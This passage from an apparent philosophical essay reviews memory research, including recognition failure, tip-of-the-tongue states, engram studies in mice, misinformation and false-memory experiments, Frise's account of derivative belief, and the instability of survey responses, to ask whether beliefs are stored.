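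Tulving and Thomson showed in 1973 that people can fail to recognise a word they can recall. *Encoding specificity revisited* describes how people first studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER". They then saw "lake" and wrote down six words it brought to mind, which often included "water". Next they looked through their own lists and circled any words they remembered studying. Finally, they saw "whisky" and tried to recall its partner. In the first experiment, they recognised only 24 per cent of the studied words they had just written down, but recalled 63 per cent when they saw the original partners.

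The usual explanation is that people had stored WATER as something to mix with whisky and did not connect it with the water in a lake. If so, even the correct answer can be a poor cue for the memory of having learned it. *Encoding specificity revisited* tested this explanation by varying how well the two contexts matched. People who studied WOMAN with a contrasting word, such as "groom", recognised it 53 per cent of the time after another contrasting word, such as "man", had brought it to mind. After a similar word, such as "female", they recognised it 32 per cent of the time. People who had studied WOMAN with a similar word recognised it 46 per cent of the time after either kind of word, so matching contexts cannot be the whole explanation.

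The effect also depends on the choice of words. Olson (1975), in *Encoding Specificity*, reproduced it and then found that it came mostly from pairs in which the cue was a noun and the target, the word to remember, was an adjective. When the cue brought the target to mind more readily than the target brought the cue, recall was better than recognition. When the association was stronger in the other direction, recognition was better, and when both directions were equally strong, there was no difference. Olson thought that people learned the words as pairs, so that seeing either word made them search for the other.

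Olson's results make it hard to treat recognition failure as a general law of memory, though it still happens in some cases. Similar failures occur with general knowledge, when people fail to recognise a famous person's surname but later recall it from a description. These failures are very rare, at 1.4 per cent, for surnames that only one famous person has, such as Kierkegaard.

People can also produce the right word without remembering it. In *Recallable but not recognizable*, Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021) had students study 24 words, then answer cues with a studied word or, if they couldn't, with the first word that came to mind. After each answer, the students said whether they had studied that word. They denied having studied 22 per cent of the studied words they produced, compared with 7 per cent when they had no cues. The cues were so strongly related to the words that, on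 average, 58 per cent of people who had not studied the words would give the right one by free association. In Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, the figure was between 5 and 8 per cent.

Electrical activity in the brain also differed between the words that students recognised and those they did not. Ozubko and colleagues suggest that studying a word had made it come to mind more easily, even though students did not recall studying it. A student who types HORSE and then denies that it was on the list resembles Martin and Deutscher's painter, whose farmyard came from a place he did not remember seeing. Something left by the earlier experience probably affected her answer, but she does not believe that HORSE was on the list.

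### On the tip of the tongue

People sometimes retrieve part of an answer before the whole. Brown and McNeill's 1966 paper *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* describes how they brought on several hundred such states by reading students the definitions of rare words. One definition described the instrument sailors use to measure the height of the sun and stars. Students who felt close to the answer, "sextant", offered words with related meanings, such as "compass", and words with similar sounds, such as "secant" and "sextet".

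The students often knew some of the word's letters, how many syllables it had and which syllable carried the main stress. They guessed the first letter correctly 57 per cent of the time, far above chance. Brown and McNeill found that this partial information was more accurate the closer a student was to recalling the word. It is hard to see how the students could have known such things about "sextant" unless they had stored something about that word.

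The feeling of being close, like Marta's conviction that she knew the name, is weaker evidence than the letters and syllables, which an experimenter can compare with the missing word. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that one can or will remember something. Even when the feeling is right, it need not come from a trace of the missing word. A keen baseball fan may correctly expect to recognise a player's name because she would recognise most players' names, even if she has nothing in mind about this one.

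Marta's experience with her neighbour's surname is typical. Alan S. Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, reports that nearly everyone has tip-of-the-tongue states, about once a week, and that proper names often cause them. People can often recall the first letter, and about half the time they find the word during the episode. Marta needed her friend to supply the first letter, and researchers have given language models a similar hint by supplying the first piece of an answer.

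Someone may have kept only part of a word in memory, as with Konstantin's name. If a student knows that a word has two syllables and begins with "s", and then says "sextant", we learn that she had kept the rest too. If she never says it, her correct first letter doesn't tell us whether the rest was hard to reach or gone.

### Learning it faster the second time

Some memories persist even when they produce no answer, not even a partial one. Thomas Nelson looked for them in the 1970s by having people learn pairs of numbers and nouns, such as "43–dog", and testing them again weeks later. They then studied the forgotten pairs again, with some pairs unchanged and others matching the same number with a different noun. In a 1971 study, people who had failed to recall the original pairs learned 78 per cent of the unchanged pairs and 43 per cent of the changed ones.

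In 1978 Nelson applied the same method to pairs that participants had neither recalled nor recognised. The participants learned 34 per cent of the unchanged pairs and 19 per cent of the changed ones. Psychologists call the advantage for unchanged pairs "savings", because the earlier learning saves some of the work of learning them again.

The comparison with changed pairs is essential, since people might relearn old material faster merely because they had become better at learning lists or were used to the words. Groninger and Groninger (1980) took the same precaution when they re-examined Nelson's work in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*. They made their changed pairs by recombining the old numbers and nouns, so both kinds of pair contained familiar words.

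The old pair may have made the changed pair harder to learn, rather than making the unchanged one easier. Someone who once learned "43–dog" may find that "dog" gets in the way of "house". This would change the explanation of the difference, but the old pair must still have left some effect in order to interfere.

Nelson's results are good evidence that ordinary tests miss some memory traces, but poor evidence that they miss beliefs. A person who would not choose "dog" from a list does not expect it to go with 43, would not be surprised to see 43 paired with "house", and cannot use the pair to draw a conclusion. Her trace may also be too damaged to specify the noun. If it only makes "dog" easier to relearn as the word for 43, the trace account would not count it as a stored belief either, because it no longer carries the content.

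### How a cue can assemble an answer

These experiments show that the choice of cue matters, but they don't show how a cue retrieves a memory. Douglas Hintzman's MINERVA 2, a computer model from the 1980s, gives one possible mechanism in enough detail to calculate. Each experience leaves its own trace, a row of features. A feature has the value +1 or −1, or 0 if the trace contains no information about it. A cue is another row of features, with zeros for whatever the person is trying to recall.

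The model compares the cue with every trace at once. If *P*ⱼ is the value of feature *j* in the cue, and *T*ᵢⱼ is its value in trace *i*, the similarity between them is

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ *P*ⱼ*T*ᵢⱼ / *N*ᵢ

where *N*ᵢ is the number of features that have a value other than 0 in the cue, the trace or both. Features that agree add to the similarity and features that disagree reduce it, so that a perfect match scores 1. Each trace then responds with an activation equal to the cube of its similarity, *A*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ³.

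Suppose Marta has one trace of each of three neighbours, and her friend's question has similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to those traces. Their activations are 0.729, 0.125 and 0.008. The model calculates each feature of the answer by multiplying the feature's value in every trace by that trace's activation and adding the results. Hintzman called the outcome an echo. The table shows this calculation for two features of the surname.

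| Trace | Similarity | Activation | Begins with H | Has a double l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halloran | 0.9 | 0.729 | +1 | +1 |
| Hanrahan | 0.5 | 0.125 | +1 | −1 |
| Collins | 0.2 | 0.008 | −1 | +1 |
| Echo | | | +0.846 | +0.612 |

Both results are positive, so the echo is of a name that begins with H and has a double l, which fits "Halloran". The echo's intensity is the sum of the activations, 0.862. In the model, a person recognizes a cue when a strong echo makes it seem familiar.

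Cubing gives the best match more influence. If activation were equal to similarity, five traces like the Collins one would together outweigh the Halloran trace, because five times 0.2 is 1. With cubing, it would take 92.

Now suppose the friend asks in a way that matches the Halloran trace less closely, with a similarity of 0.4, while the other two stay at 0.5 and 0.2. That trace's activation falls to 0.064. The echo for the first letter is still positive, at 0.181, but the echo for the double l is 0.064 − 0.125 + 0.008 = −0.053. Marta now leans towards "Hanrahan", although none of her traces has changed. This is one way the same store could give "Halloran" to seven prompts and "Hanrahan" to three.

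The model can also produce an answer that no trace contains. For example, three equally active traces might have the features (+1, +1, −1), (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1). Each feature is positive in two traces and negative in one, so the echo is positive on all three features, though no single trace is. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, used this property to explain how people who have seen only distorted versions of a pattern can recognise the undistorted one.

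This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find one trace behind each belief. The answer comes entirely from memory, but the person puts its parts together only when asked the question. It resembles a tacit belief, except that the person reaches it by combining memories rather than by inference. Ruling out new inference would therefore not exclude it from type C. A trace theorist who requires a stored item with the right content would have to say that the person did not believe it beforehand.

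MINERVA 2 shows that a fixed store can give different answers, but not that human memory works this way. The model keeps a separate trace of every experience, which would be demanding for a brain. It also needs a cue to compare with the traces, so it applies less naturally to the pupils Tulving and Pearlstone gave only blank lines, who had few cues beyond the request to remember the list.

### Memories that light can revive

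Experiments on people reveal memory traces only through their effects, and neuroscientists have long hoped to find the traces themselves. In the 1920s, Karl Lashley trained rats to run a maze and then removed parts of their cortex. The more tissue he removed, the less the rats remembered, but it didn't matter which part he removed, so he concluded that memories were spread throughout the brain.

Researchers can label the brain cells that are active while a mouse learns something and switch them on again later. They give the mouse genes that make active cells produce a light-sensitive protein, and control when this happens by adding a drug to its food or leaving the drug out. The mouse then receives an electric shock in a particular chamber, and normally freezes in fear when it returns there. In 2012, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Susumu Tonegawa made such mice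 freeze in a different, harmless chamber by shining light on labelled cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, used this method on memories that seemed lost. Straight after the shock, they injected some mice with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making the proteins they normally need to strengthen their connections. When these mice returned to the chamber the next day, they froze much less than untreated mice. But when the researchers put the mice in a different chamber and switched on the labelled cells, the treated mice froze about as much as the untreated ones. Researchers call this kind of trace a silent engram because artificial stimulation can activate it but natural cues cannot.

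The labelled cells of the treated mice lacked the stronger connections that learning usually produces. Ryan and colleagues therefore suggested that the memory was stored in which cells were connected, and that strengthening the connections made the memory easier to retrieve.

Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Retrieval by Activating Engram Cells in Mouse Models of Early Alzheimer's Disease*, studied mice with genes that cause a disease similar to Alzheimer's. At an early stage, these mice still froze in the chamber an hour after the shock but not a day later. Shining light on the labelled cells made the mice freeze, but when they returned to the chamber without the light, they again failed to freeze. The researchers then used rapid pulses of light to strengthen the connections leading into the labelled cells. Afterwards, the mice froze in the original chamber without more light.

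The 2016 study is better evidence than the 2015 study that the memory was still stored. In the 2015 study, the experimenters had marked the cells that were active during learning, so part of the record could be in their label, just as Gray kept a record of Kent's accident when Kent could not. The mouse must still have kept some link between those cells and fear, since otherwise the light would not have made it freeze. In the 2016 study, the chamber alone was enough to make the mouse freeze after the treatment. The light had repaired the route to the memory, and it is hard to see how it could also have supplied the information about which chamber to fear.

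More recent evidence casts doubt on part of the 2015 explanation. In *Synaptic Architecture of a Memory Engram in the Mouse Hippocampus*, Uytiepo and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopes to reconstruct the connections of cells that had been active during learning. These cells had no strong preference for connecting with one another. Instead, they had formed more contacts that each reached several cells at once, whether or not those cells had also been active. The study examined a different hippocampal pathway from the one in which Ryan and colleagues had found preferential connections, so both findings may be right. But it is no longer safe to assume that a silent engram is a group of cells wired mainly to each other.

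Other experiments study memories from infancy, which nearly everyone forgets. In *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, Guskjolen and colleagues (2018) used light to bring back fears that mice had learned as infants and no longer showed as adults. Nobody can do this to people, but in *Hippocampal Encoding of Memories in Human Infants*, Yates and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of children between four months and two years old as they looked at pictures. Children tended to look longer at a picture when it reappeared beside a new one if their hippocampus had been more active when they first saw it. Babies can evidently store something about what they see, but the children were tested within minutes, so the study cannot show that any of these memories last into adulthood.

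To say what a mouse with a silent engram expects, we also have to decide what counts as a prompt. On the existential reading, the mouse would count as expecting a shock if light were a fair prompt. But light on the labelled cells makes the mouse freeze wherever it is, even in places where it has never been shocked. This is more like making a person say "Halloran" by stimulating her brain, whatever she was asked, than like asking the mouse about the chamber. Until the treatment restored the chamber's ability to trigger the memory, there was little reason to say that the mice expected a shock there.

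### Whether anything is lost for good

Successful cues have encouraged many people to think that memory keeps everything. Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus (1980), in *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain*, asked 169 people whether everything we learn stays in the mind permanently or some details may be lost for good. Of those with graduate training in psychology, 84 per cent chose permanent storage, as did 69 per cent of the others. The most common reason they gave was that they had remembered something after not thinking of it for years.

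Some also mentioned the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who operated on patients with epilepsy while they were awake. When he touched parts of the brain with an electrode, some patients seemed to relive scenes from their past. The Loftuses pointed out that only 40 of his 1,132 patients reported any such experience. Many of the reports were of voices or music that nobody could connect with a particular event, and others resembled dreams. The Loftuses thought the patients might be constructing these scenes rather than replaying them.

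They raised similar doubts about memories recovered under hypnosis, since hypnotised people say more but also make more mistakes. They also cited their own experiments, in which misleading information changed what people later remembered and offers of money did not bring back the original memory. Perhaps the new information had replaced the old.

None of this proves that memories disappear. When every cue fails, the right one may not have been found yet, and the mice treated with anisomycin show that this explanation is sometimes correct. But it can be offered after any failure, so it gives no reason to think that storage is permanent. The memories that people eventually recover cannot show that every memory is kept either, because only memories that lasted can be recovered.

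Permanent storage would in any case be a problem for the simplest trace account. Suppose Marta once thought her neighbour was a dentist, and later learned he was a vet. If she has kept a trace of everything she learned, she has kept one of the mistake, and the right cue might bring it vividly to mind. She would then remember having thought he was a dentist, but she would no longer believe it.

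## Experiments in which the question changes what is remembered

In Elizabeth Loftus's experiments, something people read or heard after an event changed what they later said about it. This was part of why she doubted that memory keeps everything. If a question can have the same effect, an answer may reflect the question's wording rather than what the person believed beforehand.

### Cars that hit and cars that smashed

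People are bad at judging speed. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, mention a test in which Air Force personnel estimated the speed of a car going 12 miles per hour. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 50 miles per hour, even though they knew beforehand that they would have to estimate the speed.

Loftus and Palmer showed people seven short films of car crashes. After each film, people wrote an account of the crash and answered questions about it, including how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For others, the verb was "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted". The average estimate was about 32 miles per hour with "contacted" and just over 40 with "smashed into".

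The verb may have affected people's estimates without changing their memories. Someone hesitating between 30 and 40 mph might choose 40 because the verb suggested a violent crash. Loftus and Palmer therefore looked for a more lasting effect in a second experiment, described in Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)*. They showed 150 people a film of a crash, then asked 50 of them about the cars' speed using the word "smashed" and another 50 using "hit". The remaining 50 were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed. A bias in choosing a number cannot explain this, since the later question did not ask for one.

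Loftus recently told Zwaan, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, that people may have heard glass breaking in the film, although they didn't see any. If so, those who reported seeing broken glass may have combined a real sound with what the verb implied.

The verb's effect on speed estimates has proved hard to repeat. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list several failed attempts and report their own, in which 1,204 participants each watched a nine-second video of a crash. "Smashed" produced no higher estimates overall than "hit" or "contacted". Participants in the last experiment thought that "smashed" implied a speed of about 59 miles per hour and "contacted" about 18, so they understood the hint but did not use it. Those who had written short descriptions of the crash were more likely to give estimates that matched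 the verb. This fits the idea that a detailed memory is harder to change, but the result came from exploratory analyses, and people who write more may also have watched more carefully.

Holmes and colleagues used one video and tested people online, so their study was not an exact replication of the original. Zwaan is preparing a much larger replication, and 71 laboratories have joined it, according to his podcast *Research as it Happens*. Until its results are available, the safest conclusion is that changing a single verb sometimes changes what people say about a crash, but not reliably.

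### The hammer and the wrench

False statements about an event have a more dependable effect. In a 1978 study by Loftus, Miller and Burns, people saw a car at a road sign, later read about a different sign, and often chose the wrong one in a test. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments in *The misinformation effect*, using a crash staged in a video game. People who read a misleading statement from a supposed fellow witness chose the correct sign less often than people who read nothing about it. In a second experiment, participants chose from four signs and bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason not to repeat the statement just to please the researchers. The effect was smaller but persisted.

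Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that such results do not show that the original memory was impaired. In their experiments, people saw slides of a workman stealing from an office. He had a hammer, but some people then read a text that called it a screwdriver. In the usual test, people choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. McCloskey and Zaragoza also used a test with the hammer and a wrench, which had not appeared in the slides or the text.

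Suppose 40 people out of every 100 remember the hammer, whatever they read afterwards. The other 60 never noticed it or have forgotten it. In the group that read the accurate text, these 60 guess, and half guess correctly. In the misled group, 40 of the 60 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose that, so the other 20 guess. The table shows how many people would choose the hammer.

| Choice offered | Accurate text | Misleading text |
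|---|---|---|
| Hammer or screwdriver | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| Hammer or wrench | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 30 = 70 |

On the usual test, the misled group does much worse even though the text has not harmed any memories. If the text had erased some memories of the hammer, the misled group should also do worse when the alternative is a wrench. In six experiments using this second test, the misled group did almost as well as the others, with about 72 per cent correct compared with 75 per cent.

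Critics replied that the wrench test might miss some damage to memory, because even a faint memory of the hammer would be enough to reject a wrench. In 1989 Robert Belli, and separately Barbara Tversky and Michael Tuchin, asked about each object on its own. Misled people were less likely to say they had seen the original object. This result is not conclusive either, because someone who remembers reading about a screwdriver may infer that there was no hammer. In 1994 other researchers pooled dozens of wrench-type tests and found a small drop in accuracy among misled people. The original memory therefore seems to survive in most cases, perhaps slightly weakened.

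A misled person can answer "screwdriver" when that is an option and "hammer" when it is not. Leaving out the false answer may reveal a memory that the ordinary question hides, much as the letter H did for Marta. But if the misled person chooses the hammer over the wrench, that does not show that she believes the workman had a hammer. She may think he had a screwdriver and pick the hammer because it seems the better of two wrong answers.

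Wiechert and colleagues tried to find out why people report the false detail. In their third experiment, people received the misleading information before the original event, and the effect disappeared. This counts against the idea that people report the false detail just because it is more active in memory. It fits better with the idea that later information overwrites earlier information or blocks access to it, though changing the order may have had other effects. The experiment does not show whether the original trace is overwritten or blocked, which matters for the trace account because only a blocked trace still exists.

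### A word that was never on the list

People can also form false memories that nobody suggested to them. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read out lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all closely related to "sleep", which was not on the list. People wrote down the missing word for 40 per cent of the lists in the first experiment, and for 55 per cent in a second experiment with longer lists. When later asked which words they had heard, they accepted the missing words about as often as the real ones. Having already tried to recall a list made them more likely to accept its missing word.

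This result has held up well. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, cites the psychologist Daniel Schacter's judgement that the procedure reliably induces false memories. One explanation is that people store the general meaning of a list separately from its exact words, and the exact words fade faster. Someone who remembers only that the list was about sleeping will find "sleep" a perfect fit. Another explanation is that people thought of "sleep" as they listened, and later mistook their memory of thinking of the word for a memory of hearing it.

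### Lost in a shopping mall

Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to implant the memory of a whole event. In 1995 they gave 24 people four short stories about their childhood, supposedly supplied by an older relative. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. People wrote down what they remembered of each event and then discussed it in two interviews. By the end, six of the 24 reported a full or partial memory of getting lost.

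*Lost in the Mall Again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people, excluding anyone whose relative thought they might really have got lost. The interviewers encouraged people to keep trying and to imagine what might have happened. Researchers judged that 15 per cent had a false memory when they first wrote about the event, 19 per cent at the first interview and 35 per cent at the second. Most of these memories were partial.

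Only 14 per cent of the participants themselves said at the end that they remembered getting lost, but a further 52 per cent believed that it had happened. Nine of the 105 people who had reported no memory of it in writing now said that they remembered it, while ten of the 18 who had reported a memory now said that they did not.

In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin re-examined the transcripts of people whom the researchers had judged to have false memories. On average, these people clearly recalled fewer than two of the story's six main details, and 58 per cent of those with partial memories did not recall being lost at all. About half mentioned something that may really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, report that Andrews and Brewin's stricter rules for what counts as a memory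 reduce the rate of false memories from 35 to 4 per cent. Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, object that a false memory will naturally contain remnants of real ones, because people build memories from what they already have. Szojka and colleagues also point out that the coders within each team did not agree very well with each other.

The dispute over memories matters less for belief. Two thirds of Murphy's participants came to remember the event or believe that it happened, and most of these believed it without remembering it. Believing the event happened is reasonable when a relative who was there says so. Nobody would say that the participants had believed it all along, and a defender of the elicitation account can agree, because type C excludes prompts that supply new evidence. The crash experiments are harder to exclude this way, because "How fast were the cars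 going when they smashed into each other?" looks like an ordinary question but also suggests that the crash was bad.

### Ichabod at noon

Most psychologists now think remembering is constructive, meaning that people put a memory together when they recall it instead of retrieving a finished copy. Matthew Frise argues from this that if beliefs are stored representations, we have almost no beliefs except the ones we are using at the moment.

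Frise is responding to a puzzle about justification. Alvin Goldman imagined a man, whom Frise calls Ichabod, who formed a belief in some proposition q ten years ago on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten all of it and acquired no more. Whenever he thinks about q, he affirms it without hesitation, but at noon today he is not thinking about it. Goldman finds it obvious that Ichabod's belief is still justified at noon. This is a problem for internalism, the view that two people with the same mental lives must be equally justified in believing the same things. Nothing in Ichabod's mind at noon seems to support q, so his justification apparently comes from his past.

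Frise replies that, on the representationalist view, Ichabod has no belief in q at noon, so there is nothing to justify. He gives two arguments. The first is that the content of a belief rarely survives in memory, because it changes at three stages:

- Encoding, when information enters memory. People discard most of the detail, extract the gist, interpret it in the light of what they already know and combine the two. They also tend to remember a scene as extending further than the picture they saw.
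- Consolidation, when the information settles into long-term memory. People add content about its general features, and the process starts again each time they retrieve the information.
- Retrieval. What people recall depends on the cue and on what they have lately been thinking about. For example, people who have recently heard the name "Hickock" are more likely to give it as Buffalo Bill's surname, which was Cody.

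Frise concludes that memory mostly stores fragments from which people can produce a representation of q when prompted. Being able to produce a representation is not the same as having one. Memory also lets people think of many things that have never occurred to them, and it would be absurd to say they already believe those things.

The second argument is that even an unchanged representation would not be in the belief box, because people decide whether to accept what they retrieve only when they retrieve it. They first judge where it came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. The more detailed and vivid an image is, the more it seems to come from experience rather than imagination. How sure they feel depends partly on how quickly and easily the answer came. Suppose someone has stored a representation of beer in the fridge, which might have come from seeing the beer or from imagining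 it. She will go to the fridge because of it only if she takes it as a record of what is there, and on Frise's view she does not decide that until she retrieves it.

He also argues that the representation does not count as a belief just because it would guide her actions under the right conditions of retrieval. Under the right conditions, people also mistake things they once imagined for things that happened, so by this standard they would believe everything they have ever imagined.

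### Believing in a derivative sense

Frise does not want to say that ordinary talk about Ichabod's belief is simply a mistake. He proposes that a person S believes p in a derivative sense if and only if:

1. S is disposed to believe p.
2. S is disposed to believe that she believed p before.
3. S is not disposed to believe that her most recent attitude to p was something other than belief.

Ichabod meets all three conditions. He accepts q whenever he thinks about it, it does not strike him as a new idea, and he has no sense of having rejected or doubted it in the meantime. So at noon he believes q derivatively. Frise also counts the belief as derivatively justified, because Ichabod is disposed to believe q with justification when it comes to mind.

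The definition also has to exclude people who are merely about to form a belief. In another of Goldman's examples, a train passenger has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. If he opened them, he would at once form many beliefs about the landscape outside, such as that there is a barn by the track. He arguably meets the first condition, since he has what Audi called a disposition to believe. He fails the second because he would not think he had believed there was a barn before, and the third because he would think he had previously had no opinion about it.

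Nadia fails the second condition too, because when she works out that 112 is not divisible by 3, she knows that the answer is new to her. The definition therefore distinguishes her from the classmate who memorised the answer, which the elicitation account could not do.

But the second and third conditions concern how the past would seem to the person, and this can be wrong. Someone who has just listened to Roediger and McDermott's list, and is now thinking about lunch, would say if asked that "sleep" was on it. It would also seem to her that she had known this since she heard the list. On Frise's definition she already believes it derivatively, even though she may never have thought about it. Frise cites evidence that people often infer that they used to believe something merely because they believe it now. He could require that the person actually believed p before, but then derivative belief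 would no longer depend only on her present dispositions. He describes the definition as a first approximation.

Dispositionalists hold that Ichabod's dispositions at noon are enough for him to believe q in the full sense, not just a derivative one, even if no representation of q lasts from one occasion to the next. Frise argues that they can also explain why his belief is justified. Each time Ichabod thinks about q, something such as a recollection or a feeling of familiarity gives him a reason to accept it. The disposition to have such reasons is part of his mind at noon, which is all that internalism requires.

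Someone who is sure that people have standing beliefs, and who accepts Frise's reading of the psychology, has a reason to prefer dispositionalism. Frise remains neutral between the two views. The same experiments also weaken this reason for preferring dispositionalism, because they show how easily dispositions change. After reading about the screwdriver, a person is disposed to say different things about the workman's tool, depending on the options she is given.

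### Whether a belief needs an exact copy

Frise's first argument depends on how closely a stored representation must match the original input. Most of the changes he describes at encoding make the memory differ from the *experience*. Marta can forget how she learned her neighbour's surname without losing any of her belief about it. Most beliefs are already the gist of something, so a process that extracts the gist may preserve them quite well.

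The experiments support this distinction. The people in Loftus and Palmer's study disagreed about how fast the cars were going and whether there was broken glass, but the questions did not lead them to doubt that there had been a crash. Those who wrongly recalled the word "sleep" were right that the list was about sleeping. Frise's argument most threatens beliefs about details, such as the cars' speed or whether "sleep" was on the list.

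Frise allows that well-memorised facts may persist unchanged, but thinks it would be odd if those were our only stored beliefs. It seems less odd given how many such facts there are. People know their own names, the multiplication tables, the way home and the meanings of thousands of words. A trace theorist would expect practice to protect a memory, so it doesn't count against her theory that the best-practised beliefs last longest.

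A telephone number is a good test because remembering only its gist is useless. Someone who dials the same ten digits correctly for years may be reconstructing them each time, but something in her memory must determine which digits she gets, since the cue "my sister's number" does not. Something in Ichabod's memory must likewise determine his answer, since he arrives at q every time. Frise would say that what Ichabod has stored only gives him the *potential* to represent q. That is a fair description of a fragment that could be completed in many ways, but if his fragments yield q in response to almost any ordinary cue, it is much less clear what they lack that a stored representation of q would have.

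### Whether endorsement is ever stored

Source monitoring creates a more serious difficulty for representationalists, because a memory that could equally well be taken as fact or fantasy is not yet a belief. But source monitoring relies on clues such as vividness and detail, which depend largely on what the person has stored. Murphy's participants with false memories rated their memories of true events 6.1 out of 10 for clarity on average, and their memory of the false event 3.2. When the researchers revealed that one story was invented, 85 per cent of all participants correctly identified it, although it helped that many of the true stories were familiar in the family. Still, memories of real events usually differ from imagined ones before anyone asks about them, and this difference makes people likely to accept the real ones and reject the imagined ones.

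This also weakens the reductio. Frise is right that, under some conditions, a person would act on something she had only imagined. But a representationalist can require that the person would accept the representation under most ordinary conditions, not just under *some* suitable condition, as on the existential reading. Someone who saw beer in the fridge this morning meets this requirement, and someone who idly pictured it generally does not.

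There is some evidence that people store verdicts as well as clues. In the experiment on invented words that Mandelbaum cites, people could tell whether a sentence was true only from a verdict on the screen. A tone made them worse at remembering which sentences were false, presumably because it stopped them from storing the verdict. Frise could answer that "this was false" is just more stored content, which people must still decide to trust when they retrieve it. This answer is consistent, but people normally do go on to trust a lasting record of the verdict, and if that record is not a stored endorsement, it is hard to see what could be.

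Frise also has to explain why people accept facts whose source they have forgotten. Ichabod has forgotten all his evidence for q, so remembering a reliable source cannot be why he accepts it. Perhaps he accepts q because it feels familiar and comes to mind easily. If so, whatever he has stored produces that feeling along with the content every time. A representationalist can reasonably call that a stored belief, but she must then accept that it counts as one because of how Ichabod would respond to ordinary cues, which is much of what dispositionalists claim.

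## Surveys in which the same person gives different answers

Ichabod gives the same answer about q every time, but people are much less consistent about politics. In January and June 1980, interviewers for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey, asked the same people whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia or whether trying too hard would be a mistake. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30 per cent could have done so by chance. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) consider this fairly typical. Only about 13 per cent switched sides, and most of the other changes were into or out of the middle position or "unsure".

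### Answers with no opinion behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse drew a bleak conclusion from an earlier survey of this kind, in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 chose the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

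Converse noticed that he could predict people's answers in the third interview as well from the first interview as from the second. If opinions had been gradually changing, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart. In 1964 he proposed that the public consisted of one group with fixed views and another that answered at random. This fitted the answers almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, and less well on the others. He concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even about issues that politicians had fought over for years, and were politely choosing an answer because an interviewer had asked for one. Survey researchers call such answers "non-attitudes", where an attitude is a stance for or against something.

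Suppose that 30 people in every 100 always give the same answer and the other 70 toss a coin. Half of the coin-tossers, 35, will repeat their first answer in the second interview, so 65 people in 100 will be consistent, which matches Converse's figure of 13 in 20. After a third interview, 17 or 18 of the coin-tossers will still have given the same answer every time. More than a third of the people who have given the same answer in all three interviews will therefore have no opinion. On the universal reading of the elicitation account, they would look like firm believers after three interviews. It would take about ten interviews to identify nearly all the coin-tossers.

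Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who doesn't fit either of Converse's groups. In May 1987 the teacher emphatically told an interviewer that the government should spend more because the schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. Someone with fixed views would not have changed sides, but the teacher was not answering at random either.

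### Whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman think that people like the teacher have reasons on both sides. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration", and their model makes three assumptions:

1. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment.
3. Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to return.

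Suppose Owen has ten considerations about whether the government should spend more on public services, six for and four against. When an interviewer asks him, one of the ten comes to mind at random and he answers accordingly, so he says yes 60 per cent of the time. The chance that he gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If several considerations come to mind and he goes with the majority of them, he is more likely to give the same answer both times.

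| Considerations that come to mind | Chance that Owen says yes | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Interviewers in the 1987 study tried to find out what people's considerations were. They asked some people what had gone through their minds as they answered, and between 36 and 48 per cent of this group showed some sign of mixed feelings, depending on the issue. They had others discuss the question before answering it, and about 75 per cent of that group showed some sign of mixed feelings.

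Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks in both interviews all favoured one side repeated their answer about nine times out of ten. Those whose remarks were evenly balanced repeated theirs just over half the time. The model predicts this difference, but no issue had more than 11 people with evenly balanced remarks. People may also have made remarks to justify the answer they had just given. The difference was smaller among those who made their remarks before answering.

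Mixed feelings within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone would change their answer. The teacher showed none in either May or June. We therefore can't rely on people to tell us that their answers are unsteady, because they may not know that they would think of other reasons on another day.

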